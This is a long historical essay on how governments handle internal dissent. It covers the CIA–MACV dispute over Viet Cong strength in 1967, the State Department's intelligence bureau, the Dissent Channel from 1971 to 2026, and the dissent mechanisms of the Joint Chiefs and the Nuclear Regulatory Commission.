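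Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* reconstructs the dispute from CIA files. Ford, a retired CIA officer with friends on both sides, thinks the agency's numbers were considerably more accurate than MACV's, but he is candid about how the agency gave way.

### Who counted as the enemy

The two sides disagreed most about part-time fighters. Besides its regular units, support troops and guerrillas, the Viet Cong had an armed village militia called the self-defence forces, a secret counterpart, and groups called assault youth. Intelligence officers called these people irregulars, and older estimates put guerrillas in the same category. For years MACV had listed between 100,000 and 120,000 irregulars. George Allen, a CIA analyst who had earlier worked for military intelligence, said the figure began as a guess his team made in Saigon in early 1962.

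In 1966 CIA analysts found evidence in captured documents that the enemy had far more people than the U.S. military command in Vietnam (MACV) had counted. Sam Adams, the most persistent of the analysts, concluded by December that the total was about 600,000. His superior George Carver, who handled Vietnam for CIA director Richard Helms, did not go as far, but he advised in January 1967 that MACV's total might need to double. In May MACV put the total at 292,000, while the CIA told the State Department that it was probably around 500,000 and might be higher.

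Some of MACV's own officers agreed. The historian Edwin Moïse's guide to the records of the dispute lists a study of 18 May 1967 that greatly raised the estimates of guerrillas and militia. General Joseph McChristian, MACV's intelligence chief, sent it to Komer three days later. MACV therefore had a higher estimate from its own staff nearly four months before it rejected one from Washington.

MACV had respectable reasons for leaving the irregulars out. Part-time fighters were hard to classify, there was little information about them, and MACV thought they mattered little in combat. CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), which the agency prepared to answer Adams's public accusations, adds a technical reason. Analysts compiling an order of battle accept a unit only after meeting strict criteria, such as capturing prisoners from it or a certain number of documents from its headquarters.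 The resulting count is conservative and lags behind events. In a looser estimate, analysts can fill known gaps by judgment, which usually gives a much higher figure. Two officers could therefore honestly reach different counts for the same district. The CIA accepted that the militia was not a combat force, but wanted to count it because the United States was trying to defeat the whole organisation.

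The two sides had a real disagreement about definitions, which they could have settled by listing the militia separately, with a wide range for its size. That disagreement does not explain why the total had to stay below 300,000.

### A total fixed in advance

In July 1967 Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told Allen that he personally agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000 but could not accept it. He said the command had taken a position and his section had to keep its estimate within 300,000. Hawkins had the information and skill to judge the estimate but no safe way to disagree inside his own headquarters, so he dissented privately to an analyst at another agency.

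Analysts usually estimate each part of an enemy force and add the parts together. A ceiling reverses that order by fixing the total first, so any increase in one category has to come out of another. If Hawkins's section had found 40,000 more guerrillas, it would have had to remove 40,000 people elsewhere or drop a category.

The ceiling existed mainly because senior officers and officials feared the press. On 20 August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that including the two militia groups would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, but reporters had a figure of about 299,000. He wrote that the command had been projecting an image of success, and that newsmen would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. He wanted the militia left out. A higher total would also have made it harder for MACV to claim that the enemy was nearing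 the crossover point.

Abrams had some reason to worry. A reader who saw 299,000 one month and 430,000 the next could easily have thought that the enemy had grown by 131,000, when only the method of counting had changed. MACV could have published the old and new series side by side and explained the difference. But that would have meant admitting that it had undercounted the enemy for years, and Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, later warned him that the press would seize on that.

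### Three days in Saigon

The dispute had to be settled because Helms wanted a single number. His agency was preparing a special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the intelligence agencies, and in June he told the drafters that they had to agree. A single figure is useful to a president, who cannot easily judge between two totals 200,000 apart. But requiring agreement gives an advantage to the side most willing to refuse, and MACV's representatives had orders not to yield.

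Helms sent Carver to Saigon with a team that included Adams. On 10 September Carver cabled that MACV was stonewalling, obviously under orders, and that the team was wasting its time unless he could loosen the "straitjacket". The next day General Phillip Davidson, who had replaced McChristian, called MACV's figures a final offer and not open to discussion. Komer, who by then ran the pacification programme, spoke for an hour and opposed giving any number for the irregulars because it would produce a politically unacceptable total of over 400,000. Allen recalled that Komer was blunter over dinner, and told Carver that the true figure did not matter because somebody would leak it.

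Carver's own team was divided. One CIA colleague told Adams that the particular numbers made little difference, while the analyst from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, took positions halfway between Carver's and MACV's. Adams compared the talks to haggling in a rug bazaar. After three days of heated argument, Carver gave way. On 14 September the delegations agreed on 249,000 for the enemy's military forces, with 85,000 political cadres listed separately and no number for irregulars.

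A table in the CIA's 1975 statement gives these two figures as the tops of ranges and lists the estimates each side had brought to the negotiation.

| Category | Washington's August draft | MACV's position | September agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular units | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 |
| Support troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
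| Military forces, subtotal | 221,000–281,000 | 213,000 | 224,000–249,000 |
| Political cadres | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars | 120,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Total | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 |

From the August draft to the agreement, the total fell by 132,000 at the low end and 157,000 at the high end. Dropping the irregulars accounts for 120,000 of each reduction. For the remaining military forces, MACV accepted between 11,000 and 36,000 more than it had proposed. CIA relied on this concession when it denied Adams's charge that Washington had simply taken the military's numbers. The denial is fair for guerrillas and support troops, but it leaves out the irregulars, who mattered most.

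The agencies published the estimate on 13 November. They wrote in the text that the self-defence militia might have numbered about 150,000 in early 1966, and that the whole communist organisation was considerably larger than its military forces. The conclusions at the front gave only the smaller military figures. Ford argues that caveats deep in the text could not offset these numbers, and compares a total of at most 208,000 with the 285,000 to 305,000 in the previous year's estimate. His 208,000 omits the support troops, who bring the total to between 223,000 and 248,000, and the categories had also changed between the two years. His argument is still persuasive, because a hurried reader who compared only the two totals would have concluded that the enemy was shrinking fast.

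MACV encouraged that conclusion by announcing in November that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000. A senior CIA officer who saw a draft of the announcement called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village."

### Did Helms order the compromise?

Adams and Komer, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, both said that Helms ordered Carver to settle. Helms's biographer Thomas Powers dates the cable containing the order to 11 September. Carver denied this, saying in 1992 that he had suggested the deal to Westmoreland and then told Helms, who gave him no orders. Helms did not remember sending such a cable. The 1975 statement says that there was none, but its cover note shows that Carver had helped to check the statement.

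Ford found no order in the files available to him, but he did find a cable of 13 September in which Carver reported a compromise and asked for Helms's approval. The documents therefore favour Carver's version, although a cable could have gone missing. Whether there was an order may not matter much, because Helms said Carver already knew his view that they had to produce agreed figures and that it hardly mattered which ones. Helms was also in a sharper dispute with the military and the White House over whether bombing was working, and Powers thinks he did not want a second one.

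It is also uncertain whether anyone deceived President Johnson. In 1982 the television network CBS broadcast a documentary based on Adams's charges, and Westmoreland sued. Moïse judges that the programme established fairly well that officers had deliberately distorted the estimates, but wrongly let viewers believe Johnson knew nothing. A CIA official of the time also had the impression that Helms had told the President the count might be too low. Moïse, who has written a book on the dispute and admits he is not neutral, rejects the political scientist James Wirtz's view that the argument arose mainly from different definitions of an enemy combatant. Both explanations have some force, but Abrams's cable, written to a superior at the time, is hard to reconcile with a purely technical quarrel because his argument for omitting the militia concerned newspaper coverage.

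### After the Tet Offensive

At the end of January 1968 communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. MACV estimated that 77,000 enemy troops had taken part, and reported 38,600 of them killed. CIA analysts pointed out that this meant half the attackers had died. At the usual ratio of 1.5 wounded for each man killed, another 57,900 would have been wounded, for a total of 96,500 casualties in a force of 77,000. The figures could not be reconciled if the dead included irregulars who were missing from the order of battle. In March General DePuy told a group of the President's senior advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, compared the claimed losses with the official strength and asked whom the United States was still fighting.

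The CIA soon abandoned the September agreement. By May it put enemy strength at 450,000 to 600,000, while the military still held to 280,000 to 330,000. The agencies never resolved the difference. Nobody ever counted the Viet Cong, so Tet could not prove that 500,000 was correct, but by late February the CIA had enough evidence to conclude that many irregulars had fought in the offensive. Carver kept defending his agreement, arguing that the enemy's failure to keep up the offensive showed that the agreed figures had been about right.

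The CIA also mishandled dissent within its own ranks. In November and December 1967, a small group of analysts at its Saigon station, led by Bob Layton, warned in three assessments that the enemy was preparing an all-out, nationwide offensive. Analysts at headquarters thought that Hanoi would stay with a long war of attrition, and they distributed a study to that effect on 8 December, the same day Layton's group sent its fullest warning. A week later, Carver forwarded Layton's paper to Rostow at the White House, but wrote in a note that it was not the CIA's considered view and that its assumptions looked questionable. After the offensive, Johnson and Rostow both cited the paper as evidence that they had seen the attack coming.

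### McNamara's private doubts

In 1966, after a year of bombing North Vietnam, Secretary of Defense McNamara asked the CIA for a private assessment of whether the enemy could and would keep fighting. The CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist* (1966) reported that after almost 18 months of bombing, the North's transport system was working better than when the bombing began. It also said the estimate of irregulars might need "drastic upward revision", so McNamara had been warned of the problem a year before the Saigon conference.

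In April 1967 McNamara went further and asked the CIA for regular assessments, independent of the military, of enemy strength, the bombing and pacification. The head of the CIA's analysts later said that no civilian intelligence agency had before challenged an army in the field about its order of battle. One of the compilers of the Pentagon Papers, who had access to McNamara's private papers, recalled that McNamara had taken to writing "I don't believe it" in the margins of military reports from Vietnam.

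Yet the strategy continued. McNamara's request made it harder for the CIA to insist on its own estimate. Helms saw that a civilian agency reporting separately on enemy strength would cause trouble with the military, so he pushed harder for an agreed figure. McNamara also kept his doubts private, so they created no public pressure.

Thomas Hughes, who directed the State Department's intelligence bureau from 1963 to 1969, describes a common pattern in *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*. Prominent officials were "hawks by day and doves by night", sending President Johnson confidential memos against escalation while supporting him in public. They rarely showed each other these memos, so few of them knew how many colleagues agreed. Johnson could encourage some of them to keep writing, confident that they would stay loyal in public. He punished others. After Vice President Hubert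 Humphrey wrote him a private memo against escalation in February 1965, Johnson shut him out of Vietnam policy for the rest of the year.

Other historians put more weight on how the White House made decisions. Reinstein (2018), in *The Way a Drunk Uses a Lamp Post*, argues that Kennedy and Johnson filtered out intelligence that contradicted their belief that losing South Vietnam was unthinkable. Both made major decisions in informal meetings of trusted advisers, so they could easily leave out an analyst who brought bad news. Reinstein also blames the analysts, many of whom cited no sources and used vague language, which made their papers easier to ignore.

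Johnson turned towards negotiations in March 1968, after Carver and two other officials had given his advisers a much more pessimistic briefing than they expected. McNamara had already left the Pentagon. Ford considers the briefing a smaller influence than the shock of Tet, growing opposition at home and the defection of former supporters of the war.

### The State Department's small bureau

Hughes's organisation, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), had about 350 staff, of whom no more than a dozen analysts worked on Vietnam. It produced the October 1963 memo on war statistics that so angered McNamara. In *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*, Prados explains how Louis Sarris, INR's analyst for South Vietnam, prepared it. Sarris needed only the military's own reports and the freedom to draw his own conclusion from them. He compared reports from before and after the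 summer's political crisis and found that since July, enemy attacks had risen, while the numbers of prisoners, defectors and captured weapons had all fallen.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent McNamara a long rebuttal in which they stressed that the civilians lacked military experience. McNamara passed it to Secretary of State Dean Rusk and offered to drop the matter if Rusk would say that his department did not issue military appraisals without consulting the Pentagon. Hughes told Rusk that he had not become director to be told what to report. Rusk gave McNamara the assurance anyway, but he did not punish Sarris or withdraw the paper.

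Accounts differ on how much the promise constrained INR. Prados says it meant nothing in practice, since Rusk never enforced it and INR wrote many later papers on military subjects without complaint. Hughes writes that the bureau did consult the Pentagon afterwards. Sarris's office also spent much of the next few years on South Vietnamese politics, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that analysts felt free to repeat the exercise. They did repeat it in late 1967 and nobody objected, but by then McNamara had doubts of his own.

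INR could also put its disagreement in print, because an agency that rejected part of a national estimate could state its position in its own words in a footnote. INR did this several times in 1964 and 1965, mostly to argue that bombing would not make Hanoi give in. In June 1965 the other agencies adopted that view. In September Hughes dissented from an entire estimate, and his sixteen paragraphs took up almost half the document.

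Objecting could also backfire. In early 1963 INR's analysts complained that a draft estimate on South Vietnam was not pessimistic enough. Because they objected, the board of agency heads had to examine the draft closely, and CIA director John McCone sent it back to be rewritten with advice from officials who had served in Vietnam. The new version reported that communist progress had been blunted and the situation was improving. Riots began less than four weeks later, and by November the South Vietnamese president was dead.

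### INR's record, including its misses

In late 1968 Hughes commissioned a review of what the bureau had written about Vietnam over eight years. Two former INR analysts, Dorothy Avery and W. Dean Howells, finished it in 1969, and a former head of INR's East Asia office added a critique. Time magazine overstated the bureau's accuracy when it reported in 1971 that the bureau had been right in almost every case. The reviewers were also insiders, and Avery had been INR's main analyst on North Vietnam.

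INR's biggest mistake concerned China. In its 1965 dissents, INR repeatedly warned that heavier bombing would probably bring Chinese aircraft into the war, but they never came. The analysts later argued that they had been wrong for the right reasons. Prados gives them some support, since Beijing had agreed to send pilots before changing its mind, and it did send thousands of troops to the North. Fear of China may also have restrained American bombing, in which case INR's warnings helped keep Chinese aircraft out of the war. However, a forecaster could defend almost any false alarm this way.

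The review also treated a reported North Vietnamese attack on American ships on 4 August 1964 as real, although it never happened. Hughes says he and others at INR doubted it within days. INR analysts wrongly expected the main attack of early 1968 to be on the American base at Khe Sanh, and on the first day of Tet they did not think the attacks on cities had replaced it. They also failed to foresee another wave of attacks that August.

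INR's most famous dissent came much later, in October 2002, when the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate which found that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. INR put its disagreement in the same document. It considered the evidence inadequate, and accepted Energy Department experts' view that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were poorly suited to enriching uranium. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious. Congress authorised the use of force that month. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. However, INR did not dissent from the estimate's finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

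### Which protections mattered

CIA analysts and Sarris seem to have needed separate data less than they needed access to the reports behind the military's totals. Ford says in *Unpopular Pessimism* that the CIA's Vietnam analysts had no special sources or methods, and Sarris worked entirely from military statistics. Sarris could not have found his unfavourable trends in a briefing that gave only the military's conclusions. The CIA did have an advantage in the order-of-battle dispute, because it used intercepted radio signals and MACV generally did not.

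A separate chain of command mattered more. Many working-level DIA analysts suspected that MACV's totals were too low, but their agency belonged to the Pentagon and kept insisting on the official figures. Those analysts could at least doubt the number openly among colleagues, which Hawkins could not do because he worked for Westmoreland. CIA analysts could argue for a total of 500,000 in official papers for months. But their independence did not extend to their director, Helms, because he had to keep working with the military and the White House.

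Signatures helped INR avoid that problem. Its director signed its research papers, circulated them across the government and briefed senior State Department officials the next morning, so everyone knew who had reached the conclusion and whom to question. Hughes admits that luck helped too, because INR's analysts and leaders happened to agree about Vietnam. He also credits Rusk, who favoured a firm stance in the war but defended the bureau's right to contradict him. A less tolerant Secretary of State could have replaced the director, even if the papers were still signed.

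The right to print a dissent is valuable because an agency can use it to show readers that experts disagree, and why, even if it loses the argument. INR had that right in 1967, but its representative joined the Saigon agreement. The bureau had only one or two people to examine enemy strength, while the CIA had what one INR manager called platoons, so INR was poorly placed to defend a rival number. Frequent dissents also did harm, according to Hughes, who said in 1991 that the disputes of 1964 and 1965 had made senior readers impatient and probably discredited the agencies with the President.

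### Removals and cuts in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, removed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy. The council prepares national intelligence estimates, and a month earlier it had concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had asserted the opposite when he invoked a wartime law to deport people he accused of belonging to the gang. The council's assessment recorded a partial disagreement from the FBI, so the practice of printing agencies' dissents was still working. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

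In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the DIA. The agency had assessed, preliminarily and with low confidence, that American air strikes in June had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted that they had obliterated it. Officials attributed the dismissal to a loss of confidence. The same month Gabbard announced that she would cut the staff of her office, which she called bloated and inefficient, by more than 40 per cent and save $700 million a year. She also revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of abusing the public trust.

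The timing makes retaliation plausible in the first two cases but does not prove it. Officials who serve at a superior's pleasure lose their posts for many reasons, and the government has not published the records that would settle the question. The staff cuts are weaker evidence because a large office may be overstaffed, though fewer analysts will have less time to check anyone's figures. For people still in these jobs, the true motive may matter less than what they infer from the sequence of events, and Curlee's warning about silence rests on that inference.

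Dissenting intelligence officials had better protection in 1963 than in 2025. McNamara also complained about an unwelcome assessment, but he had to take his complaint to Rusk, who placated him and kept the analyst, Sarris, as INR's lead on South Vietnam for years. In 2025, the officials responsible for protecting the council's leaders and the head of the DIA removed them.

### What old cases can prove

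Archives are good evidence of how an institution handled a disagreement. Abrams's cable establishes why he wanted the militia left out, and Carver's cables show that he believed MACV had a fixed ceiling. Archives are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the dispute had gone differently. If the November 1967 estimate had been 500,000, Johnson might have changed course a few months earlier, or he might have ignored it as he ignored the CIA's reports on bombing. Some of the most quotable evidence is also not archival. Komer's remark over dinner, for example, comes from Allen, who repeated it to Ford 23 years later.

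The larger difficulty is that people remember dissenters who turned out to be right. Suppose that officials write 100 dissents and 30 prove correct. If historians later write about 25 of the correct ones and only five of the others, 83 per cent of the famous dissents will be correct, compared with 30 per cent of all dissents. A government that relied on the famous cases would defer to dissenters far too often. The INR review is useful because it covers the bureau's major papers over eight years, including its failures, but it is still a single bureau's review of itself.

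Carver's career shows how selectively dissent is remembered. On 11 February 1968, less than two weeks after Tet began, Helms met a dozen of the CIA's Vietnam specialists, nearly all of whom were deeply pessimistic. Only Carver disagreed, and he wrote to Helms afterwards to say that he was out of step with his colleagues and to give his reasons. Hardly anyone cites this as courageous dissent, because he was arguing that the war was going better than the other specialists thought.

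## Track records: formal dissent channels

George Ball opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government for almost five years, and nobody punished him for it. He was the State Department's second-ranking official from late 1961 until 1966. In November 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending the first forces would lead to 300,000 American troops in Vietnam within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy. The United States had about 385,000 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1966.

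Even Ball had trouble getting his views to the President. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum questioning the assumptions behind the war and gave it to McNamara, Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, but none of them passed it on. Johnson had already approved sustained bombing of the North when he read it in late February 1965, after Ball gave a copy to a White House aide. Ball had better access after that. In July he urged Johnson to cut his losses, and at one meeting he showed him a chart of how public support for the Korean War had fallen as American casualties rose. A week later Johnson announced that he was raising the American force in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

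James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and then at the White House, thought that Ball's freedom to object had made escalation easier. Thomson (1968) wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* that colleagues encouraged Ball to become the house devil's advocate and invited him to speak before each escalation. Ball felt he had done his duty, his colleagues felt they had given the other side a fair hearing, and the escalation went ahead. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. He also described a trap for more junior doubters, who kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence on the next.

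Thomson saw these habits firsthand, but he could not know whether Johnson would have hesitated longer without Ball in the room. Ball's dissent was more than a ritual, since Johnson questioned him at length in July 1965 and other advisers wrote rebuttals. Excluding a dissenter could also be worse. Johnson shut out Hubert Humphrey after a single memo, and Humphrey had no further chance to persuade him that year. Ball later resented being labeled a devil's advocate, which he said Johnson had used to hide a real disagreement from outsiders. The label may have weakened his case, since in experiments groups tend to respond less to assigned dissent than to sincere dissent.

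### How the Dissent Channel began

Many younger diplomats who opposed the war lacked the access to top officials that Ball's rank gave him. In 1970 a group of them signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Some accounts give 20 signers and others more than 50. The letter leaked. According to Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire all the signers, but it did not.

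The department was already reviewing how it managed its staff, and in February 1971 it announced that officers could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The announcement did not specify who would receive these statements or what the recipient had to do. In November a cable set out procedures and stressed that dissent should stay within the department, at least at first. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that nobody had to act on a dissent, and the group asked for a named office that would distribute each message and reply to it. The department agreed in April 1972 and gave the job to the Secretary's Policy Planning Staff.

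One purpose of the channel was probably to stop leaks, given how the Cambodia letter had reached the press. Sceptics suspected that this was the real purpose, and the New York Times suggested it as early as November 1971, according to Kai Bird, writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in the 1980s. But the department also promised to answer dissenters, because its junior staff insisted, and it had no need to do so if it only wanted to prevent leaks.

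### What the manual promises

The most detailed public rules are in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual. The channel was open to any American citizen employed by the department or by the agencies then attached to it, but not to contractors, retirees or foreign staff. That excludes most of the local employees on whom embassies depend, and would exclude a contractor who maintained a decision-support system and found a fault in its advice.

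A message sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel had to concern substantive foreign policy, and its author was supposed to try ordinary routes first. It needed no clearance, and an ambassador who disagreed with it still had to authorise its prompt transmission. Policy Planning then sent copies to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and three other officials. Its director had to acknowledge the message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The chair of the Open Forum reviewed each reply before it went out.

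The rules on retaliation barred supervisors from mentioning a dissent unfavourably in a performance review or revealing who had written it. An author who suspected retaliation could go to the inspector general, and a supervisor who retaliated risked a reprimand, suspension or dismissal.

These promises have a weak foundation, because the manual bases the whole programme on the Secretary's general authority to manage the department. The person whose policy is being challenged is therefore also responsible for protecting the dissenter. Federal whistleblower law adds little protection, because it generally does not cover disagreement with a lawful policy. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 comparison of dissent channels at six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes fear of reprisal and few successes. It recommends that Congress explicitly protect policy dissent.

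### How often staff have used it

Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The most in one year was 33, in 1977. An older count in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) gives 30 for that year and two for 2000. Nine a year is very few for a department with well over 10,000 American employees.

The number of messages a dissent channel receives does not measure how much disagreement there was. The channel receives ten messages if 20 officials object strongly to a policy and half of them write separately, but also if 1,000 object and only one in a hundred writes. Staff may send few messages in a year because they are content, because their bosses listen to them in meetings, or because they are afraid. A high count can be a sign of trust. Messages peaked in 1977, President Carter's first year, when diplomats may have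 thought a new administration more likely to listen.

Counting messages also ignores how many people signed each one. According to an article from the University of Washington, roughly 1,000 people signed the 2017 message on the travel ban and 51 signed an earlier one on Syria, but each counts as one message. To judge whether the channel works, an outsider would need to know three things the department has not published: how many authors received a reply that dealt with their arguments, how often a policy changed, and whether authors were later promoted as often as similar colleagues.

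Opinions about the channel's influence differ. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reported that dissent messages may rarely affect foreign policy. Berndt and Holzer say that messages have prompted reviews, shifted timetables and brought new people into discussions. Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, has seen messages that outsiders have not, but she also has a reason to think well of it. The recent examples remain classified.

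### Dhaka, the travel ban and Kabul

In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, allowed his staff to send a telegram condemning Washington's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. The telegram went out under the new right to dissent, before the formal channel existed. Berndt and Holzer say that seven staff sent it, while the Congressional Research Service says that Blood and 20 others did.

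The staff had excellent independent information because they saw much of the killing themselves. But Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were using Pakistan's president as a go-between with China, and they gave that priority. They kept the policy and removed Blood from his post within months. The telegram did win support inside the State Department for the staff's view that the killing was genocide. Better evidence could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed mainly about what the United States should prioritize.

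The 2017 case began on 27 January, when President Trump halted refugee admissions and barred citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries. Within days diplomats were circulating a draft dissent. They argued that the order would shut out more than 200 million people to stop a handful of attackers, and would not make the country safer. The draft leaked, and on 30 January the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said of the diplomats, "They should either get with the program or they can go." The historian Hannah Gurman calls this a thinly veiled threat in *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, published in The Nation. The State Department's manual forbade anyone to discourage use of the channel, but it gave the dissenters little protection from the President's staff.

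Courts blocked the order in early February, and in March the administration issued a new version that left out Iraq, as the Pentagon and the State Department's leaders had requested. The lawsuits and ordinary lobbying between departments explain these changes better than the dissent does. The leak may also have done lasting harm. A 2026 article in *Speaking Out*, a column from the diplomats' union, AFSA, gives a first-hand account of appointees citing leaked dissent cables from Trump's first term as evidence that the Foreign Service is disloyal.

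The message from Kabul is the best example in the channel's favor. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy warned that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the Afghan army could collapse after American forces left. They asked for evacuation flights to begin by 1 August. Kabul fell on 15 August. A reply that took the manual's minimum of 30 working days would have reached them on 24 August, nine days after the city fell.

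Policy Planning moved faster than that. Salman Ahmed, who ran the office, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee (*Interview of Salman Ahmed*, 2024) that it replied to the cable and quickly began to study what a Taliban takeover would mean for diplomatic recognition, the law and counterterrorism. Before the cable, the office had hardly worked on Afghanistan and had no officer dedicated to the country. The dissent therefore brought in people who had no part in the existing plan, which is one of the most useful things a dissent can do. But an office without an Afghanistan specialist was poorly placed to judge whether the embassy staff were right.

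It is harder to show that the cable sped up the evacuation. The day after it was sent, on 14 July, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States, so officials must have been planning them already. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that the staff who wrote the cable had worried about what would happen after the withdrawal and had not predicted a collapse before it. He was defending his own decisions, but the distinction matters because even the staff, who were closer to the truth than official policy was, did not foresee how little time was left.

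### The channel in 2025 and 2026

Blinken said in 2021 that he read and answered every dissent. Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023) reported that staff credited the administration with being open to dissent, even during bitter arguments over Gaza. Marco Rubio, who became Secretary of State in January 2025, had as a senator asked federal investigators whether employees who called for a ceasefire in Gaza had broken the law on political activity.

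The channel's first big test under him came that March, when diplomats and aid officials objected to the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* put the number of signers at more than 700. The government closed the agency anyway. In The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the union that publishes it credits the cable with prompting inquiries from Congress. Eric Burkett, who helped write the cable, was proud of it "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been", and another drafter said that the Secretary had publicly denied that it existed. If she is right, the drafters could not count on even an acknowledgement that someone had received it.

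The State Department's manual still mentioned the channel in a subchapter revised in January 2026. But new diplomats may no longer hear of it, because orientation training has stopped covering it, according to Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*, which summarises a New York Times report. The department has also begun to consider "fidelity" in promotions, according to AlterNet's *'Sense of fear'*, which cites Politico. A promotion board could apply that standard against a dissenter without mentioning the dissent, so the old ban on unfavourable comments would offer little protection.

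Shinn's *US State Department* (2025) describes a union survey of 2,100 diplomats in which 98 per cent said morale had fallen since January. Unhappy people are more likely to answer such a survey, and low morale does not necessarily stop people from dissenting. Accounts from people who describe being afraid are more direct evidence. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) believed that the administration was using fear to stop remaining staff from disagreeing, and Curlee's *The Censorship Machine* (2026) traces similar pressure across the national security workforce. These writers are critics of the administration. The number of messages sent since 2025 is not public, and even a complete count would be hard to interpret for the reasons above.

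### The Joint Chiefs and the nuclear regulator

American law gives a few very senior officers a stronger right to dissent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the military services and several other top officers. Until 1986 they usually gave the President collective advice, and critics complained that they weakened it until everyone could agree. Congress then made their Chairman the principal military adviser. To keep him from hiding disagreement, section 151 of Title 10 of the US Code lets any other member submit advice that differs from his, which he must present at the same time as his own. He must also set up procedures so that a colleague's dissent does not unduly delay his advice.

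The main strength of this design is its timing. A dissenting chief's advice has to arrive with the recommendation it disputes, much as INR's footnotes did, whereas a Dissent Channel message may arrive weeks after a decision. The chiefs also have their own large staffs, which can check figures. However, the President does not have to reply to a dissent, and he can dismiss any of the chiefs. In February 2025 Trump removed the Chairman and the head of the Navy. There is no public evidence that either had used this right to dissent, but their colleagues could see how little job security they had.

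Because such advice is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often the chiefs use the law. A public dispute in 2010 gives some idea of how they differ when asked. The Chairman wanted Congress to let gay people serve openly, while the heads of the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps told senators that Congress should not do so during a war. Congress heard both views and ended the ban on open service within the month.

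The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a slower and more thorough process. An employee who thinks the agency has taken a wrong technical position can file a differing professional opinion. A manager then appoints a panel, normally of three, from people who were not closely involved in the original decision. The employee proposes names for one of the seats. The panel examines the technical argument and writes a report. A senior manager then makes a decision and explains the reasons for it, and the employee can appeal.

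Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formal dissent process in July 2013. New studies estimated that earthquakes on nearby faults could shake the ground harder than one of the limits in the plant's licence allowed. Peck argued that the reactors should shut down until the owner proved they were safe. The agency replied that the plant could withstand even stronger shaking, which engineers had already analysed for a different fault. Both sides accepted the new estimates but disagreed about which limit applied. Peck lost, and lost again on appeal in September 2014. But the agency had to explain in writing why it relied on one limit over the other, and it published the documents, so outside engineers could judge its answer.

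| Requirement | State's Dissent Channel | Joint Chiefs | Nuclear regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Varies with the author's post; strong in Dhaka | Strong; each service has its own staff | Good; authors can use technical files and their own calculations |
| Skill and time | Skilled authors, but often too late | Skilled; arrives with the main advice | Skilled reviewers; can take over a year |
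| Protected route | Firm rules that the Secretary can change or ignore | Guaranteed delivery, no job security | Rules against retaliation and a right of appeal |
| Duty to answer | Written reply, with no outside review of its reasoning | None | Panel report and reasoned decision |

The regulator's process is the best template for a dispute over a model's assumptions or an AI system's error rate, because someone with technical skill has to check the claim. But the panel and the deciding manager all work for the agency whose position is in question, and a 14-month review would be too slow for a minister deciding what to do about troops at the border.

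### Does a channel isolate disagreement?

Thomson's complaint about Ball can apply to an entire institution. A department's leaders can cite its formal dissent channel as proof of openness while keeping disagreement out of the meetings where they make decisions. Gurman made a similar charge about the early Dissent Channel, which Nixon's officials advertised to reporters as a way for ordinary diplomats to influence policy. The rule that dissenters should try other routes first makes this worse, because the policy may be hard to reverse by the time they have.

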